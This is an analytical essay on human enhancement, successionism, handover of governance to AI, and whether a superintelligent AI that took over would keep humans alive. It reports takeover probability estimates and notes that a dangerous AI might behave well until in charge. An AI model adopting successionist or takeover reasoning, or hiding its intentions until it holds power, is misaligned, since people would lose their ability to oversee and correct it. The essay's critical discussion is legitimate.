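High scores can sound more impressive than they are. *The “Smarter” Babies of Silicon Valley* describes a couple who chose an embryo in the 99th percentile for predicted intelligence. If the score explains 14% of the variance in IQ, children with such a score would average about 13 points above the population mean, but roughly one in six would still fall below it.

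Selection could have much larger effects if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. They could then breed several generations of embryos in a laboratory before anyone was born. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by as much as 65 points. Nobody has yet done this with human embryos.

A child selected as an embryo today will turn 18 in about 2045. That is only two years before the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect agreement that artificial general intelligence exists, and five years before the panel's experts expect it. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will be able to replace an AI company's research staff while this child is still a baby. Even if the slow forecasts are right, the first adults selected as embryos will be few and only slightly more intelligent than they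 would otherwise have been.

### Editing genes

Gene editing changes a person's DNA directly, so it could add variants that neither parent has. In the best-known method, CRISPR, a strand of RNA guides an enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA there, and the cell alters the gene as it tries to repair the cut.

Gene editing works well for some diseases caused by a single gene. In the trial that supported the first approved CRISPR treatment, for sickle-cell disease, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an edit designed for his own rare mutation.

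Intelligence is much harder to edit. It depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and researchers often can't tell which of several neighbouring variants matters. Each edit adds a risk of damaging something else. Much of the brain's development happens early, so doctors would probably have to edit embryos to achieve a large effect. These children would grow up no faster than children from selected embryos. Many countries ban such edits. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, went to prison.

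### Uploading a mind

Uploading a person's mind would remove the biological limits altogether. Scientists would scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, then simulate them on a computer. The resulting upload could run faster than a brain and copy itself, which might lead to an economy run by uploads.

Researchers are a long way from doing this. In 2024 an international team published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many. Another team mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, which produced 1,400 terabytes of data. At that resolution, a whole human brain would produce about 1.7 billion terabytes.

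Besides the wiring diagram, a simulation of a working mind needs to capture how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience. In 1986, biologists published the wiring diagram of a worm with just 302 nerve cells, but decades of work on simulations have reproduced only parts of its behaviour.

AI would probably speed up all of this research, as Kurzweil might reply, but uploads would then arrive after very capable AI and have to catch up with it. AI can also do less to shorten the years a child takes to grow up, or the time doctors need to find out whether an implant is still safe after a decade.

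### Would an enhanced person still add anything?

A faster connection to a computer may not help much if the brain is slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister compared measurements of typing, gaming, memory contests and other activities, and found that people think and act at about ten bits per second, even though their senses take in around a billion. They expect someone with an implant to communicate at about the same rate, so a telephone would work just as well. Other neuroscientists object that this figure covers deliberate choices and leaves out the fast, unconscious control of the body, but people would need to make deliberate choices to direct or check an AI.

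A person can be useful without a fast connection. The head of a large company can direct thousands of people with a few sentences a day, and someone could direct AI agents in the same way, though that requires good judgement more than an implant. Kurzweil's version avoids the bottleneck by adding artificial thinking capacity to the brain, so less has to pass through the biological part. But if the artificial part does most of the thinking, it might do better without the biological part.

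People could once improve on a chess computer's play. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong computer alone. Chess programs have since become far stronger. In top correspondence chess, where players can consult programs for days before each move, almost every game now ends in a draw. This leaves little room for a human to improve on the program, although so many draws would also hide a small advantage from human help.

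Studies of other tasks have had similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to gain when the human was better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. They also tended to do worse at making decisions, while the results for creating content were better.

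In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, for example, Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who relied on other sources such as search engines. The people using models often left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from the model's suggestions.

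These results complicate Catalini and colleagues' argument, because checking an AI's work means deciding when to trust it, and people in these experiments often decided badly. Training and better interfaces might help, since most participants had little practice with the systems, and Kasparov's amateurs won because they had a better method than their opponents.

Human checkers can also be useful without being better than the AI overall, because they can sometimes catch or exploit its mistakes. In 2023, the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against one of the strongest Go programs by using a weakness that another program had found. But Pelrine needed no enhancement to do this, and developers can train AI to correct weaknesses that people find.

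The evidence supports enhancement as a way to help people use and supervise AI for longer, but gives little reason to think any of the four technologies will let people match AI that keeps improving at its present speed.

### Objections to enhancement

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts modest enhancement but rejects the radical kind. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that people who change too much may lose their connection to the lives and relationships they value now. Someone who becomes vastly more intelligent may no longer care about her old friends or the work she wanted to finish.

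Bostrom considers the same worry and thinks that becoming posthuman could still be good for people. Summarizing his argument, Shores (2009) gives the example of a farmer, who does not have to remain a farmer just because she is one now. Children also change enormously as they grow up, and few people think of this as losing the child. But children usually have fewer settled commitments to give up, so the comparison is weaker for a fifty-year-old parent.

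Agar objects to uploading because a computer copy might have no conscious experience, in which case anyone who destroyed their brain to make one would have died. He thinks the possible benefits don't justify the risk, especially if people can improve themselves in other ways. A scan that left the original brain intact would avoid this danger, but it wouldn't make the original person any more capable.

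In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that equal rights rest on a shared human nature, and that altering it could destroy the basis for them. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replies that both humans and posthumans can have dignity. People already differ greatly in intelligence and strength without losing their equal rights. This answers Fukuyama's point about the basis of rights, but it does not guarantee that enhanced people would respect everyone else's.

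In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), the philosopher Michael Sandel objects to the wish to control everything about ourselves and our children. He thinks parents should accept children as gifts, not as products of design. He also fears that enhancement would weaken solidarity. Successful people who see their talents as luck have a reason to share their wealth, but if they or their parents chose those talents, they may think they owe others nothing. This matters for basic income, which depends on fortunate people being willing to pay for it.

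Critics reply that parents already try to shape their children with schools and music lessons, often while loving them as they are. Sandel accepts medicine that restores health, but the line between treatment and enhancement is hard to draw. A drug that prevents memory loss at 80 might also improve memory at 40. Sandel's concern about parents applies less directly to adults who choose to change themselves.

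Enhancement might also stop being a free choice. If most applicants for a job have memory-improving implants, someone who refuses brain surgery may not get hired. Catalini and colleagues fear a divide between a highly productive elite and a large "unaugmented underclass", and they want governments to make augmentation as widely available as literacy. Bostrom likewise describes transhumanists as favouring wide access and individual choice. But free access would remove only the cost, not the pressure to enhance. It could even increase that pressure, because employers and other parents would find it harder to accept a refusal.

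This pressure would probably be strongest while people still competed with one another for work. Under full automation, an implant would help someone get a job only if it let them outperform the machines.

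## Left behind or replaced

People who don't enhance themselves could fall behind those who do, and poor countries could fall behind the countries that own the AI. Machines could also surpass all humans, enhanced or not, and might then replace them.

### Unenhanced people beside enhanced ones

Enhanced people would have the biggest advantage where one person's gain is another's loss, as with top jobs, elections and homes in the best places. Someone else's better memory doesn't make anyone worse at raising children or enjoying a meal. The gap might close, since someone who refuses an implant at 30 can accept a cheaper and safer one at 40, although nobody can choose the genes they were born with.

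Some people would refuse enhancement for good, much as the Amish in North America refuse many modern technologies. There are now around 400,000 Amish, so a group can do well beside a richer and more technically advanced society. But it needs that society's tolerance. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, but it could have ruled against them. An unenhanced minority would need the same tolerance from people more intelligent than its own members.

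### Poor countries in an automated economy

Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue in *The Invisibility Hypothesis* that many people in poor countries could lose their place in the economy well before machines can do their jobs. As AI takes over decisions about loans, insurance and contracts, it will favour people whose identity, transactions and output a machine can verify. Anyone without such records becomes "economically invisible".

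Suppose a woman sells vegetables from a stall for cash. She might reliably repay a loan, but an automated lender can't check her earnings and turns her down. Without the loan she can't open a shop with a till and a bank account, so next year she still has no record of her earnings. In 2018, the International Labour Organization counted about two billion people, 61% of the world's workers, in informal work like hers.

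Full automation would make the position of poor populations worse. Colonial powers treated people brutally but needed their labour. In the bleakest future that Lechuga López and Lara describe, the automated economy doesn't need poor populations as workers or customers, so it excludes them instead of exploiting them. Their land and minerals would still be valuable, but outsiders could use these with very little local help. People who can't strike or take their business elsewhere also lose most of their political leverage.

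The paper also describes a good future, in which cheap AI gives a remote village the same medical advice and teaching as a rich city. According to the paper, a more unequal version of the present is more likely than either extreme. Whole nations probably wouldn't drop out of the AI economy, because well-connected elites in poor countries would remain part of it while their poorest neighbours fell further behind.

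The paper does not test this hypothesis. Automated lending can also make people more visible to lenders. M-Shwari, a service launched in Kenya in 2012, lends small sums to people with no credit history based on how they use their phones and mobile money. Lenders who want more customers have a reason to look for such records. But under full automation, a lender that knew everything about the vegetable seller's business would still refuse her the loan if robots had made her stall unprofitable.

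### Living on the edge of an upload economy

Elon Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that AI would probably exceed the combined intelligence of all humans within about five years. According to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*, he said humans would be to such AI as chimpanzees are to humans, and doubted that the chimpanzees would be in charge.

Humans could lose their lead and still live comfortably. The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed account of a peaceful outcome like this in *The Age of Em* (2016). In his scenario, scientists learn to make uploads, which he calls "ems" (short for emulations), before anyone builds other human-level AI.

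Employers scan a small number of excellent workers and make as many copies, called ems, as they like. The supply of workers grows until wages fall to roughly the cost of running an em, which needs only hardware, energy and cooling. Biological humans need food and housing, so they can't work for so little. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human. Ems live mostly in a few hot, dense cities, work largely in virtual reality, and often exist for only one task.

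Raising and training a worker takes about twenty years, but a factory could make hardware for new ems in days, so Hanson thinks the economy might double every month. Twelve doublings would multiply output by 4,096, so $1,000 in assets that grew at the same rate would be worth $4.1 million after a year. Humans would live away from the em cities on the returns from their shares and land, like wealthy retirees.

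People without assets would depend on others. The poorest half of humanity owns only about 2% of the world's wealth, according to the *World Inequality Report 2022*. But supporting them would take very little of a much larger economy's output. A worldwide basic income of $12,000 per adult would take close to 60% of world output today, but only about 0.015% if output doubled every month for a year.

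Hanson expects ems to respect human property because they would rely on the same laws, banks and contracts to protect their own. An em that voted to seize human assets would make its own savings less safe. Many ems would also remember being human and have human friends and relatives. Hanson compares humans with today's retirees, who own a great deal and produce little, yet workers rarely think of robbing them.

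These protections would have to last through an era that Hanson thinks might be over in a year or two but would feel like one or two thousand years to a typical em. Few human owners or their heirs have kept anything for that long. The economist Bryan Caplan rejects the forecast of monthly doubling and thinks employers would mostly copy docile people, though Hanson disputes both points. If Caplan is right about docility, human property might be safer, but the ems would live much like slaves.

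Much of Hanson's economic argument also applies to AI that isn't copied from a human brain, since it would be just as cheap to duplicate. But this AI would have no memories of being human, so his point about friends and relatives doesn't apply.

### The case for welcoming successors

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the bearer of civilisation. Tech Policy Press' *Digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* distinguishes this from the hope of becoming digital oneself, using the investor Peter Thiel as an example. Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should endure, but he later spoke of people uploading their own minds. A successful upload would preserve a particular person, which might not be true of an AI successor.

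In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described the machines that would succeed humans as our children. Parents don't usually think it a tragedy when their children outlive and outdo them. Moravec expected intelligent machines to learn from people, carry on their culture and eventually outgrow them. He expected humans to live well on the machines' work for a while and then fade away.

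This could happen without violence. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and 8.3 billion people would become about 8 million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn from rewards, thinks succession is inevitable. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. An inevitable event can still be terrible, but Sutton also thinks people should consider being proud of their part in moving the universe from life that merely copies itself to life that someone has designed.

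Daniel Faggella, who hosts The Trajectory, a podcast about intelligence beyond humanity, sets a higher standard with his "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should prefer it to decide the future in their place. It must be conscious and keep developing new powers and forms of life, so many possible AIs would not qualify. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) interprets Faggella as believing that humans have a duty to create a superior species and step aside. Shapiro once believed this himself. He now disagrees, but still sees no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines.

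In Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Davis imagines aliens who visit our part of the galaxy in 10,000 years and find only a superintelligence. She thinks creating it could have been the meaning of human life. A superintelligence trained on human writing would carry traces of nearly everyone who ever posted online, and it would be better equipped than people to discover whatever meaning the universe has. Davis accepts that having a purpose is not enough. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined humans learning that aliens had bred them for food, which would explain why humans exist but would not be comforting. So her argument requires the superintelligence to be good, which she calls the most tenuous part.

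Davis was responding to Musk, who wrote in 2014 that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main program. On 5 October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats this as a recasting of his old warning. He may not have meant that humans should disappear. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reports that he told a podcast on 1 December that he wanted both humanity and AI to develop.

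The successionist argument can be put in three steps:

1. What matters morally is minds, and what they experience and achieve, not which species they belong to.
2. AI minds could have much more of this than human minds.
3. So the replacement of humanity by AI need not be a loss, and might be a gain.

The first premise is appealing because almost everyone would think it wrong to torture an intelligent alien, even though it isn't human. The second relies on software being easy to copy, not having to age, and possibly having experiences that no brain can have.

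But both premises could be true without giving anyone a reason to remove humans. They support adding AI minds, and there is plenty of room for humans too. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so successors that spread through space could leave the planet to people and give up very little energy. *Epistle to the successor*, written as a letter to future AI, adds that preserving humanity leaves open the chance of discovering new reasons to value it. In an interview on The Trajectory, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he thinks of the successor as a wiser civilisation that uses AI. Faggella could reply that his main concern is who decides the future, and that humans might survive under a worthy successor, but that would be an argument for humans giving up power rather than being replaced.

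### Would the successors be conscious?

A machine could be smarter than any person without feeling anything. Bostrom compared a world run by such machines to a Disneyland with no children, full of marvels that nobody enjoys. Anyone who thinks value depends on experience would consider it a total loss if these machines replaced people.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk no longer worries much about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

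Nobody has a reliable way to check whether an AI is conscious. A language model trained on human writing can describe grief convincingly whether or not it feels any. Scientists disagree about what to look for. Some think any system that processes information in the right way would be conscious. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in *The Feeling of Life Itself* (2019), argues that consciousness depends on the physical structure of the machine, so an ordinary computer would have almost none even if it simulated a human brain perfectly. The philosopher David Chalmers estimated in 2023 that the language models of the time had less than a 10% chance of being conscious, but thought a chance of 25% or more was reasonable for systems that might follow within a decade.

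A successionist could accept that AI minds might not be conscious and still favour replacing humanity with them. If conscious AI minds would hold a thousand times as much value as humanity, a 10% chance that they are conscious gives an expected value a hundred times as large as humanity's. However, concern for total value is a better argument for waiting until we know whether they are conscious. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom pointed out that the future could be so long that reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years.

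### Would they have values that people could endorse?

Davis sees no reason to assume that digital minds would have worse moral judgement than biological ones, because being made of carbon doesn't make anyone better at telling right from wrong. The values of digital minds might seem strange, but much of what people now call moral progress would have seemed strange to their ancestors. Hanson makes a similar point about descendants. A medieval bishop would have hated much about modern Europe, but few people think he should have been able to prevent it.

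Critics can accept the point about carbon and still doubt that AI would care about people. People care about one another because they evolved in groups and spent years depending on their parents, and AI has no such history. Training on human writing might teach AI to understand compassion without making it compassionate, just as a con artist can understand trust without being trustworthy. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, implies that a superintelligence could devote itself to something worthless. Davis concedes that AI might destroy human civilisation out of indifference, as builders destroy ant colonies.

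Hanson's comparison also understates the possible change. The bishop and a modern European both know hunger, friendship and the fear of death, however much they disagree. A civilisation of machines that cared only about listing prime numbers would know none of these.

Forethought, a research group, argues that giving AI roughly the values people hold now and locking them in would probably lose almost all the value the future could have. It would prefer AIs that revise their values through careful reflection, though it also considers the worry that these AIs might discover moral truths that people find alien. If an AI reached a conclusion that horrified everyone, people would struggle to tell whether it had understood something new or gone badly wrong. They could ask it to convince well-informed critics over many years before giving it any power they couldn't take back. But an AI that argues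 better than any human could still persuade people of something false.

### Is it a bias to favour humans?

Many successionists think preferring humans resembles racism. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark recalls Google co-founder Larry Page accusing Musk of being "speciesist" for treating digital life as inferior. The philosopher Peter Singer made the idea of speciesism famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he criticised people for ignoring the suffering of other animals.

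Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without humans. Williams thought a person who helped the aliens would be betraying their own side, and that people don't have to justify their loyalty from the point of view of the universe. Similarly, a father who rescues his own daughter first from a burning school isn't claiming that she matters more than the other children.

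Successionists can reply that partiality has limits. It would be wrong for the father to push other children back into the fire to give his daughter more room. Similarly, loyalty might entitle humans to refuse to be replaced, but not to enslave conscious AI. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* goes further, arguing that once people explain what makes human life valuable, they have to admit that something else could have more of it. The commenter concludes that people shouldn't rule out every form of succession now, even though many forms are obviously bad.

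That reply assumes that if people have reason to value something, they have reason to replace it with something more valuable. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people also have reason to keep the particular valuable things that already exist. Few people would demolish a medieval cathedral to build a slightly better one. Someone who agrees with Cohen can accept both premises of the successionist argument, value AI minds for their own sake, and still see the end of humanity as a loss. But Cohen did not think this reason outweighs every other, and an enormous gain elsewhere might outweigh it.

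### Replacement without consent

The philosopher Émile Torres objects that a tiny group is deciding everyone's future. Torres claims in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want superintelligence or digital posthumans to take over, but cites no poll. The objection would still have force if more people wanted this than Torres thinks. A town council can't demolish an unwilling family's house without legal authority and compensation, however many neighbours approve, and people would lose far more than a house if humanity were replaced.

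Even some people building AI feel they have no choice. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he sounded as if someone else had already decided it. He was describing humans losing power, not being replaced. Still, it is hard to say who has agreed to this outcome if even the people building AI consider it inevitable.

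Successionists can answer that people are rarely asked to consent to big changes. Nobody voted on the industrial revolution, and no generation gets to approve the next. But weavers who lost their livelihoods to machines could look for other work, and their children could join the new society, while people replaced by AI would have no such chance. Davis compares humanity to the immigrants who came through Ellis Island, but most of them had chosen to leave home.

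Another argument for replacing humans, that keeping them in charge would deprive trillions of possible AI minds of their lives, depends on giving beings who might never exist the same claims as living people. If nobody creates a mind, no one is there to miss the life it would have had, while people alive now have plans, families and a strong interest in not dying. Most people would not allow a doctor to kill one patient and create two happier ones, even if that increased total happiness.

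Moravec's peaceful version is much harder to reject on grounds of consent. If couples freely chose to have one child or none because they preferred the company of machines, humanity could disappear without anyone being forced, though perhaps no one would have chosen that result.

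## Kept and cared for by machines

People could also survive without owning much or deciding anything, if machines chose to look after them. For more than fifty years, people who expect machines to become smarter than us have compared this life to a pet's, sometimes with dread and sometimes enthusiastically.

### The pet comparison

In 1970, Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that, if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Minsky later disputed parts of the article. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, told Omni magazine in 1987 that he could imagine a time when "we will be to robots what dogs are to humans", and that he was rooting for the machines. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* calls this a warning in its headline, but the article describes companionship and loyalty, which fits Shannon's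 enthusiasm better.

Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, warmed to the idea of people becoming pets during 2015. In March he wondered whether people would be gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on. By June he thought that being a pet might be good for us, because such clever machines would understand that they had to preserve nature, including people. He said he had started feeding his own dog fillet steak because he wanted to treat others as he would like to be treated.

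Elon Musk used the comparison to pets as a warning. In 2015 he told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that people would be like a pet Labrador if they were lucky, and a year later he argued for brain implants to keep people from becoming house cats. The investor Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, reports that Musk has since come to accept that people will be like pet Labradors. Musk may not have accepted this entirely. According to an Axios report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism*, he recently repeated the Labrador remark but has also backed technology to give people a continued advantage.

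The attractive version comes from the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. The Culture is a civilisation without money or compulsory work, run by vastly intelligent AIs called Minds. Its human citizens live for centuries and spend their time on games, parties, art and travel. The Minds could manage without them but look after them anyway. According to Parekh, Musk calls these novels the best picture of a future with AI, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, once called the Culture the closest picture of a good one.

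Banks gave his humans more freedom than any pet has. They can leave, and when the Culture votes for war, citizens who object break away and form their own society. But in *The Player of Games* (1988), agents of the Minds manipulate a bored champion game player into a mission that helps bring down a cruel empire. They hide the mission's real purpose from him, so he can't make an informed choice about whether to go.

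### Pets, reserve animals, wards and children

A machine could keep people in several ways, and they differ in what the keeper cares about.

Pet owners usually love their pets, but they also make decisions for them. A family doesn't ask its dog before moving to another city, and it decides whether the dog will have puppies. People also breed pets to suit their own tastes. Breeders gave pugs flat faces because buyers found them endearing, and many pugs now struggle to breathe. A machine that was fond of people in this way might breed them to be sweeter and more docile, and remain fond of them afterward.

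The keeper of a zoo or nature reserve cares more about preserving a species than about individual animals. In 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because his genes were already common in the European breeding programme. But animals on a large reserve live much as they would without a keeper. Humans on a similar reserve might govern themselves for centuries and rarely notice that they were confined, as long as their population didn't grow too large and they didn't try to build a rival AI.

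A ward is a person whose guardian makes decisions for them. The guardian doesn't own the ward and must act in the ward's interests, and a court can end the arrangement. Even so, guardianship can be hard to escape. The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years under a conservatorship, a form of guardianship, while recording albums and performing for large audiences. She got out because a judge had authority over her guardians, but nobody would have that authority over a superintelligence.

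Parents also make decisions for their children, but they expect the children to decide for themselves eventually. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern AI, said at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers should try to give AI "maternal instincts". His reason was that a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. An AI that cared about people as a mother does would not want to remove that instinct from itself, because it would not want them to die. Hinton admitted that he did not know how to build such an AI.

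A baby has limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. Her devotion is also a product of evolution, which AI has not been through. Even if developers could copy the instinct, people would not grow up as babies do unless they could enhance themselves enough to catch up with the AI. Otherwise they would stay dependent on it for good, more like wards than children.

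### The case for handover

People could also deliberately give an AI they judge benevolent the lasting authority to direct society, an idea called handover. Scott Alexander defends it in *Against Against Handover* (2026), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He rejects successionism, the view that AIs should replace humans, and argues that people should put their own interests first. He claims that well-aligned AIs, whose goals match those interests, might serve them better than human rulers do.

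Alexander thinks AI rule sounds repugnant mainly to people who see the state as the expression of a nation, led by one of their own. He prefers the liberal view of the state as a provider of order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, cities would eventually use them, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. White Americans who voted for Barack Obama presumably wanted competence, courage and good judgement rather than a president who resembled them, and an AI might have more of each than a human politician.

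He also thinks human rule has a poor record. Better politicians could have saved lives and lifted people out of poverty, and he expects that if American politics keeps getting worse at its recent rate for another fifty years, it will probably end in dictatorship, civil war or "some form of annihilation". The famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward is a far worse example than any he gives. It killed roughly 30 million people around 1960, partly because local officials were afraid to report bad harvests. A ruler that knew the real harvests and had no pride to protect would not have made that mistake.

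Alexander describes five possible arrangements. The first and weakest, Kemalist AI, is named after Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, whose army later removed governments that it thought had betrayed his principles. Democracy survives today partly because a would-be tyrant needs workers and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI could replace both, and whoever commanded the military AIs could then seize power. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff shared the command, they could still seize power together. Requiring 51% of voters to personally approve every order might prevent this, but Alexander doubts that anyone would adopt such a rule, so he would make the AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself.

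Humans would still write the laws under this arrangement, but machines would be the final judges of whether a government was democratic. Alexander says this is not fundamentally different from relying on human soldiers, just more final. However, human soldiers judge orders differently, so some may refuse an order that others obey, while a million copies of one AI would share any mistake about what democracy requires.

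In Alexander's next version, President Claude, a constitutional amendment allows an AI to run for president. A perfectly aligned future Claude, Anthropic's AI model, runs against four human politicians in 2028. It cannot lie, wants only to serve, knows when to consult wiser people, and agrees with the reader on policy more than any rival does. Alexander asks whether the reader would really vote for someone else.

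In the Parliament of Angels, every citizen has an AI representative. People train theirs by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire or naming a political commentator they mostly agree with. The AI then negotiates with everyone else's and votes as its owner would if they had better information and thousands of hours to spare. The owner can overrule it on any issue. Californians already vote directly on many laws, and Alexander complains that interest groups hide large payments to themselves in proposals with attractive names. An AI representative would read the full text of each proposal before voting.

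The fourth version on Parekh's list is Night Watchman. Political philosophers use this name for a state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves everything else to them. An AI with only these duties would do a little more than Tegmark's Gatekeeper, which interferes only to stop a rival superintelligence.

The strongest version is called God. People build a godlike AI, become convinced that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The AI then chooses a direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo reads the essay as favouring this version, and Parekh calls it Alexander's top vision.

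God is the clearest case of handover. Voters could remove an AI president at the next election, and citizens could overrule their angels, so these versions might be no more permanent than an ordinary government. They would become handover if people stopped using those powers, or if the AI became so persuasive that voters never wanted to use them.

Much of Alexander's argument depends on his assumption that the AI is good. He compares the AI to a woodworking machine that cuts almost perfect right angles, which no carpenter can do by hand. But a buyer can check a right angle with a set square, while nobody has a comparable tool for checking the intentions of a mind smarter than their own, and a dangerous AI would have good reason to behave well until it was in charge. Teslo asks how people could determine that an AI was benevolent. If they could, the practical case for handing over control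 would be very strong, and opponents would have to argue that being ruled is bad even when the ruler is good.

### Who wants handover?

Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the large AI companies holds some version of this view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside those companies, according to Parekh. The estimate is one writer's impression after a few weeks in San Francisco, not a survey result. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says handover is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members in AI safety.

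Williams thinks Amodei's writing implies support for handing governance to AI. Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, points to a 2023 Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by God in a box". Amodei denies holding this view and calls turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He says advocates of autocracy have promised faster and better decisions for thousands of years. The usual answer is that efficiency never justifies giving up self-determination, and he says this applies word for word to AI. He is more open to AI that drives cars or designs drugs without much human help, because performing a task is different from governing. Mowshowitz finds this denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements and doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval.

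Mowshowitz opposes handover, but he thinks the AI companies have no better plan. He considers every alternative he knows of either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. The researcher Boaz Barak, for example, wants trustworthy AIs to monitor the others so that humans stay in control, but he concedes that this will fail on the current path. Mowshowitz adds that Barak's plan would require limiting the pace of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce a limit. For people who think someone will build superintelligence regardless, the lack of a better alternative is a stronger argument for handover than the virtues of an imaginary AI.

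### Would a superintelligence keep people at all?

In a handover, people would choose an AI because they expected it to look after them. An AI could also take power without asking. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks there is a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year. Such an AI might or might not let people live.

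Christiano has argued that an AI that took over might spare humans, because doing so would take so few of its resources. An AI that devoted even a trillionth of its resources to respecting the wishes of weaker beings could keep everyone alive. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most humans at 11%, so he expected most people to survive in about half of takeovers.

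Sunlight shows how small the cost is. Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and leaves a gap so that light still reaches the Earth. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit, and the Earth blocks only a small disc of it. The share that the AI gives up is:

(Earth's radius ÷ twice its distance from the Sun)² = (6,371 km ÷ 299 million km)² ≈ 0.00000000045

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. That is 450 times as much as a trillionth, but an AI with collectors around 450 similar stars would give up about a trillionth of its energy by leaving the Earth in full sunlight.

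Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, replied in a 2024 essay that being able to afford something is no reason to buy it. His example was the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion at the time. The same share of Arnault's fortune is $77, and he will not send someone that much just because they ask.

The comparison is less convincing because many people could ask Arnault for $77, but an AI would have only one humanity to save. Giving that amount to everyone on Earth would cost him more than $600 billion, several times what he has. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes a similar point, and another notes that people do spend money on endangered species. The world spent roughly $130 billion on protecting nature in 2019, or about 0.15% of its output. If an AI used the same share of the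 Sun's energy for humans, they would get more than three million times as much as the Earth now receives.

People have nevertheless wiped out many species, usually because saving them would have got in the way of something else. The same could happen to humans. The Earth is a convenient source of material for an AI that wants to build quickly, and waste heat from its collectors could make the planet too hot to live on. A patient AI could start with Mercury or the asteroids instead. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that about one part in five billion of the universe moves out of reach each year as it expands, so waiting a year would mean losing even less than giving up the sunlight. But an AI that cared much more about this year than next year would see any delay as a large loss.

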